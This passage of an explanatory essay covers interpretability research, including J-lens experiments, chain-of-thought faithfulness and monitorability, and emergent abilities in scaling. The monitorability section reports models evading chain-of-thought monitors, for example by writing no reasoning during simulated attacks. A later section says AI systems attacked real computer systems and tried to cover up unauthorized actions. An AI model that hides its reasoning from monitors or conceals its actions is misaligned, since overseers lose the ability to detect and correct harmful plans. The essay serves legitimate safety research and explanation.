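Gurnee and colleagues also tried to remove the J-space. They set the ten most active J-lens directions to zero at each position over a range of layers, but left alone the directions for words the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions that required an unspoken step fell almost to zero. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding an answer stated in a passage. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

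The model also stayed fluent without the J-space. On ordinary text, its predictions changed mostly where they depended on something it had inferred, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and there it gave plausible but more generic continuations.

A test with Spanish passages shows this division. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space and asked about the passage. The model identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. The model must therefore also record the language outside the J-space and use that record for writing.

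The word "Spanish" was also readable in the J-space while the model continued the passage, but it had no effect on the continuation. So, as with a successful probe, finding a word in the J-space doesn't show that the model is using it for its current task.

### Doubts about the J-space

The J-lens can find only concepts that a word can express. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that each direction corresponds to a single token and that many concepts need several, though they have extended the method to some longer phrases. A more basic difficulty is that some of a network's categories have no name, like the chess ideas that grandmasters had to learn from AlphaZero's moves. The J-lens would miss such an idea or show the nearest familiar words, which a reader could easily mistake for the idea itself.

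A concept's absence from the J-space is also weak evidence that the model isn't using it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this, but they did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. The failures with number words are ambiguous for the same reason. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for those words may poorly match the states it uses.

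The comparison with a "global workspace" is also open to question. The term comes from a theory of the brain that Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop. In that theory, many specialised processes work separately and share some of their results through a common workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

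In one version of the theory, information enters the workspace when it is suddenly amplified, in an all-or-nothing way. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by giving the model a mixture of two country names as a single input. In the early layers, the model's internal state varied smoothly with the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other. They caution that it is unclear whether this matches what happens in the brain. They also found no clearly separate specialised processes, and a single pass through a transformer has none of the feedback loops that the theory describes in the brain.

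None of this affects the spider experiment, because it doesn't depend on a theory of the brain. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work neither shows nor rules out that Claude has subjective experiences.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The easiest way to follow a model's reasoning would be to read its chain of thought, the text in which many language models work towards an answer before giving it. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Removing the J-space harmed Sonnet 4.5's answers to school maths problems much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The written steps seem to have replaced some of what the model would otherwise have kept in its internal state.

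A written explanation can still be wrong about what the model did, as with the addition. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reports what actually led to the answer. To measure this, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint that favours a certain answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is B. If the hint makes the model switch to B, a faithful text should mention it:

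faithfulness = texts that mention the hint / answers that the hint changed

If the hint changes 40 answers and the text mentions it in 10 of those cases, the score is 25%. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models pushed towards wrong answers often wrote explanations that justified those answers. *What's the plan?* notes that Chen and colleagues found the same in newer reasoning models in 2025. It concludes that a model must already represent the suggested answer when it starts to write a justification, much as Haiku represented a rhyme before it wrote the line.

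The hint test covers only influences that researchers planted themselves. Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning to test whether the model uses it. Suppose a model calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and writes that 21 × 2 is 42. Researchers could change the 42 to 44 and see whether the final answer rises from 49 to 51. If it stays at 49, the model isn't relying on the written step. That is quite possible, because Opus 4.5 can do this calculation without writing anything, and Gurnee and colleagues could read 21, 42 and 49, in that order, in its J-space.

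For safety, *monitorability* matters more than whether a model's chain of thought is completely faithful. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm, from its chain of thought, actions or activations. A chain of thought that misdescribes how a model adds numbers may still reveal a plan to delete a file.

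### Newer models reveal less

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without a chain of thought, and the second is controllability, or changing what the chain of thought contains when told to. Models that predicted text better before any further training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, could increase controllability, and so could training on text written by other models. Pachocki and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their text.

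OpenAI had already seen this in GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's safety documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI measured controllability on more than 13,000 tasks. The table shows how often each model followed an instruction to modify its reasoning, for texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

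| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought, the model sometimes wrote much less of it. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and only sent commands to its tools.

These results may not reflect how Astra normally behaves. OpenAI points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which its researchers told the model to evade monitoring. The company has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. But monitorability has also decreased for reasons other than deliberate evasion. *Astra appears to think without showing its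 work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say the model reasons less in visible text. It adds that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to disclose such changes.

The trend has continued in later models and at another company. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, according to the November documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

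If a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, a harmless-looking text is weaker evidence that it has no harmful plan. Suppose a model forms a harmful plan in 200 of 20,000 tasks and always has to write the plan down, and a monitor detects 95% of written plans with no false alarms. The monitor misses 10 plans among the 19,810 texts it passes as safe, or about one in 2,000. If the model can keep half of its plans out of the text, the monitor catches 95 and misses 105, or about one in 190 of the texts it passes. A text that passes is then about ten times as likely to conceal a plan, even though the monitor still detects 95% of written plans.

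This makes methods that examine activations more useful, and OpenAI is also investigating them. The J-lens is one candidate because it can reveal intermediate steps that a model never writes down. But it was built to find states that a model is disposed to put into words. Further experiments are needed to show whether it works equally well on models that put less of their reasoning into words.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

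For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by dividing them into readable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

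One of his reasons is that models are becoming harder to monitor. If they do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers need tools now that can examine activations, even if those tools are imperfect. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. To find the cause of such an incident, investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation led to the decision. They can look for a specific answer without describing the rest of the model. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

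Researchers at Google DeepMind had made a similar change earlier. Neel Nanda began *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about that decision, with Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. Researchers could make progress on this practical problem without a nearly complete explanation of the model. Nanda's team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on tasks that can show whether a method works.

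The results of circuit tracing support the change of direction. The method gives a satisfying account of a quarter of short prompts, and some of them take hours of work, so it is poorly suited to an agent that has written thousands of lines of code. The J-lens explains much less about how each step works, but researchers can apply it to any text and immediately get a list of words.

There is still a good case for seeking a complete description. Researchers who investigate an incident or build a monitor for a known kind of misbehaviour know roughly what they are looking for. They are unlikely to find a problem that nobody has thought of, especially if it lies in the nine tenths or more of a model's activity that the J-space leaves out. A complete description could also help to rule out rare failures, which no sample of explained cases can do. A monitor for harmful plans also wouldn't show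 whether an AI system is sentient or might deserve rights, which Amodei says opacity makes harder to judge.

Ambitious research has also produced ideas that the practical work relies on. Gurnee and colleagues reused the planned rhyme as one of their tests, and earlier detailed work on how a model counts the characters in a line gave them a clear case of a calculation that doesn't pass through the J-space. If everyone worked only on problems whose solutions would be useful within 18 months, later researchers might have fewer such findings to use. The older aim still has support. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, a survey of this kind of research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time, and its list of names includes Chris Olah, David Bau and Leo Gao.

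## What scaling makes hard to predict

Even a complete description of one language model might not fit the next, larger one. Before training a larger model, developers can closely forecast how well it will predict text on average. Their forecasts of its particular abilities are much less reliable, and they have hardly any way to forecast how its internal states will be organised.

### A smooth curve for average error

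Developers call a model's average prediction error its loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to a model's size, its data or its computing power. A common form for size is

L(N) = E + A / N^α

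N is the number of parameters. E is the loss that remains however large the model is, since nobody can predict exactly how a text will continue. Researchers choose A and α to fit the losses of models they have already trained. The table uses the invented values E = 1.8, A = 400 and α = 0.3.

| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.6 | 7% |
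| 10 billion | 2.2 | 11% |
| 100 billion | 2.0 | 14% |
| 1 trillion | 1.9 | 15% |

Each tenfold increase in size brings half the improvement of the one before. Someone who had trained only the two smallest models and knew E could predict the other two rows.

Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, writes that scaling laws have motivated large investments in energy, computing power and data. These laws were first found by observation, and he notes that a theory explaining how language models improve with more data has emerged only recently. He also thinks researchers barely understand what the resulting systems can do or where they fail.

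The loss is a poor measure of particular abilities because it averages over every kind of token. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model raises the probability of those answers from 0.1 to 0.9. It has more or less learned arithmetic. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0002, too little to notice on the loss curve. A slight improvement at placing commas could lower the average just as much. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work showing that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks.

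### Abilities that small models seem to lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note that the loss follows a smooth curve over a more than ten-million-fold range of scale, but on some tests models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size. They call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. By their definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the smaller models' scores.

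One example is arithmetic with numbers of two or three digits. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they had 68 billion. On exam questions from 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some methods of improving a model also worked only on large ones. Asking a model to write out its reasoning helped only from about 100 billion parameters. Training to follow instructions made the 8-billion-parameter version of one model worse and the version with about 70 billion better. Another group soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design.

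The Word in Context test shows how such a jump can mislead experts. In this test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example first. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and they proposed training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. Another group later trained PaLM, which reads in one direction like GPT-3, and it scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, so the obstacle had apparently been size.

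Better training data can lower the model size an ability needs, so Wei and colleagues don't treat that size as fixed. For example, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters later beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the exam questions.

### Whether the measure creates the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, solves the problem with probability p¹⁰.

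| Probability of getting a step right | Probability of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.50 would probably solve none of the problems in a test of 200, so it would appear to have no ability. Going from 0.80 to 0.99 improves per-step accuracy by about a quarter but multiplies the number of solved problems by eight. Steady improvement in per-step accuracy therefore looks like a sudden new ability.

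When the three researchers gave models credit for each correct digit in an addition problem, their scores rose gradually with model size, according to Quanta Magazine. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that bigger models perform better, but that there is no evidence that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general form of the argument. If a hidden score rises smoothly with scale *s*, for instance as *a* log *s* + *b*, and a test is passed only when the score exceeds a threshold *τ*, then the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at one particular scale, even though the hidden score is still rising smoothly there.

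### What the reply leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply and thought it incomplete. Many of their examples are classification tasks, which have a single answer and no chain of steps whose success rates multiply. They also measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks with sudden jumps. The loss improved even among small models that scored near chance, which is consistent with the reply, but they couldn't tell from it at what size the scores would start to rise.

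In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence that scoring isn't the whole explanation. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of the same text, then gave them 12 tests in English and Chinese. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions and two versions of a set of school maths problems. On these, models of every size performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

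For the exam questions, Du and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that a model gave to the correct choice. This measure can change gradually, yet it also stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2. The multiple-choice format is probably not the cause, because scores on a reading comprehension test with a very similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the questions differ in difficulty.

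They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the choices, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but that doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer and colleagues, because a Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. A model that picks one of four answers at random with complete confidence averages 1.5. If it instead gives each answer a probability of 25%, its average halves to 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer.

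The models in this study differed only in size and amount of training, and any two with the same loss had about the same scores. This is consistent with the finding that models with equal loss can differ, because those models may have had different training data or designs. A loss threshold such as 2.2 therefore applies only to one way of building models.

Tests of whether models track objects in a story show how much the apparent threshold for an ability can depend on the test. Researchers using numbered boxes had found this ability in models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and extensive training on computer code. Drożdż and Heilbron used short stories in more natural language and found it at 410 million parameters. With the same stories, training OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their scores by up to 52 percentage points when they had to name the object's location. The training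 didn't improve scores, and sometimes lowered them, when the researchers only compared the probabilities of two continuations. A developer who used only the first test might conclude that instruction training had created an ability that the models mostly had already.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress. The answer depends on the purpose. The finer measure is usually better for understanding what changed inside a model. But eight correct steps are useless to someone who needs a program to carry out a ten-step bank transfer, so for that person the jump from 11% to 90% in completed transfers is real.

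A finer measure also doesn't make the jump easy to forecast. Suppose small models suggest that a larger one will get each step right with probability 0.95, and the actual probability is 0.98. That is a good forecast by most standards, but the model solves 82% of ten-step problems instead of the expected 60%.

### Forecasting test scores from smaller models

Researchers often forecast a large model's test scores in two stages. They estimate its loss from smaller models, then use another fitted curve to convert that loss into a score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead relates scores directly to the training budget. It reports that scores on several popular benchmarks follow a direct scaling law.

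*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes forecasts of task performance as much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of the scaling laws fitted to particular tasks extend reliably to larger models. These results are compatible with the more encouraging ones if performance follows a smooth curve on a few benchmarks but not on most tasks. Some researchers have developed ways to identify the predictable tasks, but these don't make the other tasks easier to forecast.

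Training after pre-training adds to the uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling* cites studies in which this later training brings out abilities a model already had, so models built with similar amounts of computing power end up with very different scores. It also mentions that forecasts can look better than they are when developers train their models on the kind of task a benchmark contains. Scores then follow computing power more closely but are a weaker guide to what the models can do elsewhere.

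Some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off, and some get worse, and no simple family of curves fits them all. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a formula to forecast a model's accuracy. The network's inputs are the model's earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens, which show differences that an average loss would hide. Across 66 tasks, the forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. They also worked on families of models that were not in the network's training data.

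An average error of 2 points is impressive, but it could include a large error on a single task, which is the kind of surprise that matters most. If a method were off by 1 point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on the last, its average error would still be just under 2. There is no sign in the paper's abstract that this happened. The forecasting network is itself a neural network, so a good forecast doesn't explain why a model will improve.

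*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* addresses the easier problem of predicting which of several models will do best on a task. The method runs each model once over expert solutions and ranks the models by measures computed from their predictions. A developer can use the ranking to choose between two training recipes without knowing whether either model will be good enough.

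All of these methods forecast performance on a particular test, so they can't predict an ability that no one has thought to test. Wei and colleagues point out that pre-training doesn't explicitly include the tasks people later give a model, and that nobody is likely to know the full range of tasks it can do.

### When something new forms inside

A sudden change in a network's score doesn't show whether its internals also changed suddenly, and the internals can change a great deal without affecting the score. The best-known example of such hidden change is grokking, in which a network switches late in training from memorising to a general method. A network learning clock addition can memorise its training examples, then keep guessing at new pairs of hours for a long time before it starts to get them right.

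Researchers who analysed the inside of such networks found that the general method had been forming gradually while the score on new pairs was still about what guessing would give. As a simplified example, suppose that on a new pair the memorised answers push the network towards a wrong hour with a strength of 5, while a circuit for real addition pushes towards the right hour with a strength that grows from 1 to 2 to 4. The answer stays wrong throughout, although the circuit is mostly formed by the end. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which slowly shrinks the memorised part because it needs more weights to do the same job. When the memorised part's strength falls below 4, the answer becomes right.

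A researcher who knew what the circuit looked like could therefore predict the improvement. But researchers have usually worked out what to look for by studying a network that had already learned the method, so this is little help in predicting an ability that no network has yet.

Du and colleagues suggest that something related to grokking may happen in large language models. Training text is a mixture of patterns, and a model may already have learned one of them, such as addition, while still predicting most of the text poorly. This would fit the late improvement on the maths problems, but Du and colleagues didn't look for a circuit.

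*From Approximation to Emergence* uses "mechanistic emergence" only for abilities that depend on a new internal mechanism, not for jumps created by a scoring rule. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) claims to have found a real reorganisation of this kind. Several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, changed abruptly at the same point. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't easily apply to these measures because they have no pass mark. However, the changes don't identify the mechanism behind them.

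### A distinction that small models lack

Researchers can also look inside models of different sizes for the same internal state. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, a study led from Brown University, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for the plausibility of events. Their sentences fall into four categories, which can be illustrated by what someone uses to chill a drink: ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense).

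For each pair of categories, the researchers took matching sentences, subtracted the activations at the end of one from those at the end of the other, and averaged the differences. This average is a direction in activation space. They tested whether a new sentence from one category lay further along that direction than a new sentence from the other. Some of the new sentences described different kinds of impossibility, such as being born with two wings, so a direction that captured only violations of physics would have done badly.

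In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated the categories at least as well as the probabilities the models gave to the sentences, and sometimes much better. In six smaller models, the directions were less reliable, and for one distinction the probabilities did better.

This isn't good evidence of a sharp threshold at 2 billion parameters. Four of the six small models are versions of GPT-2, from 2019, so their age and training data may explain part of the difference. Only two families had models both above and below 2 billion. The Llama 3.2 models had 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the OLMo 2 models had 1 billion and 7 billion.

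The order in which the distinctions appeared may be more useful for forecasting. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. Lepori and colleagues found this order as models got larger, as one model trained, and from earlier to later layers. If this order holds more widely, a researcher who found only the first two distinctions in a model could guess which would come next, but not at what size.

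The study also shows that a model's internal organisation can change without an obvious change in its output. An earlier study measured the probabilities that models gave the same sentences and reported no substantial differences with size, whereas the internal directions did improve with size. In one comparison, using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the researchers used either the internal directions or the sentence probabilities in a simple formula fitted to predict how many people would call an event possible.

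| Someone is about to stay awake for | People who said it was possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The model assigns nearly the same probability to a sentence whether it says "five hours" or "five years", but its internal states distinguish the two. The researchers report preliminary evidence that changing these states also changes what models write.

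### Whether size makes a network harder to read

Larger models have more parts to explain. GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times. At one minute each, a person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to look at them all. The neurons also form about 47 billion pairs, and a network with ten times as many neurons has about a hundred times as many pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter for any given answer, but researchers have to find the ones that do.

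Features from sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that Anthropic had found millions of features in a Claude model and had no estimate of how many remained. Finding them all might have taken more computing power than training the model. Researchers may also have to repeat the work for each new model.

However, single neurons may become easier to describe as models grow. Cammarata, quoted by thezvi, argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, as his image classifiers did, and that such neurons are easier to recognise. He reports similar results in language models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. Hindustan Times considered it too early to tell whether his approach would work for the millions of neurons in leading models.

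A narrow neuron can be hard to name. One of Cammarata's examples tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than an expensive one. That description is easy to understand, but few people would have thought to look for such a neuron.

Cammarata also compares interpretation to a crossword, in which each solved clue limits the answers to the others. On this view, understanding a whole network could be easier than understanding only the part that deals with deception, for example. He presents the boldest version of this idea as speculative. A wrong answer in a crossword also limits the others, but the solver usually discovers the mistake when a later answer doesn't fit. A description of a neuron is much less precise than a seven-letter word, so a wrong description may go unnoticed for longer.

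Redundancy could make such mistakes harder to catch, since intervening on one part may have no visible effect if other parts do the same job. The 2025 survey of emergent abilities reports that larger models can withstand more compression before their performance collapses, because they are more redundant.

AI systems now write many of the descriptions of neurons, which saves researchers much of the work, but errors in those descriptions still compound, as they do in ten-step problems. If each description has a 95% chance of being right, mistakes are independent, and explaining an answer takes 20 descriptions, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time. At 99% reliability, that rises to 82%. Narrower neurons may make each description more reliable, but a larger model may also use more neurons for each answer. Researchers found this pattern in the Gemma 3 models when they counted the neurons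 needed per token. Reading a large model's chain of thought isn't a dependable substitute, because models that predict text better also tend to be better at reasoning without writing it down.
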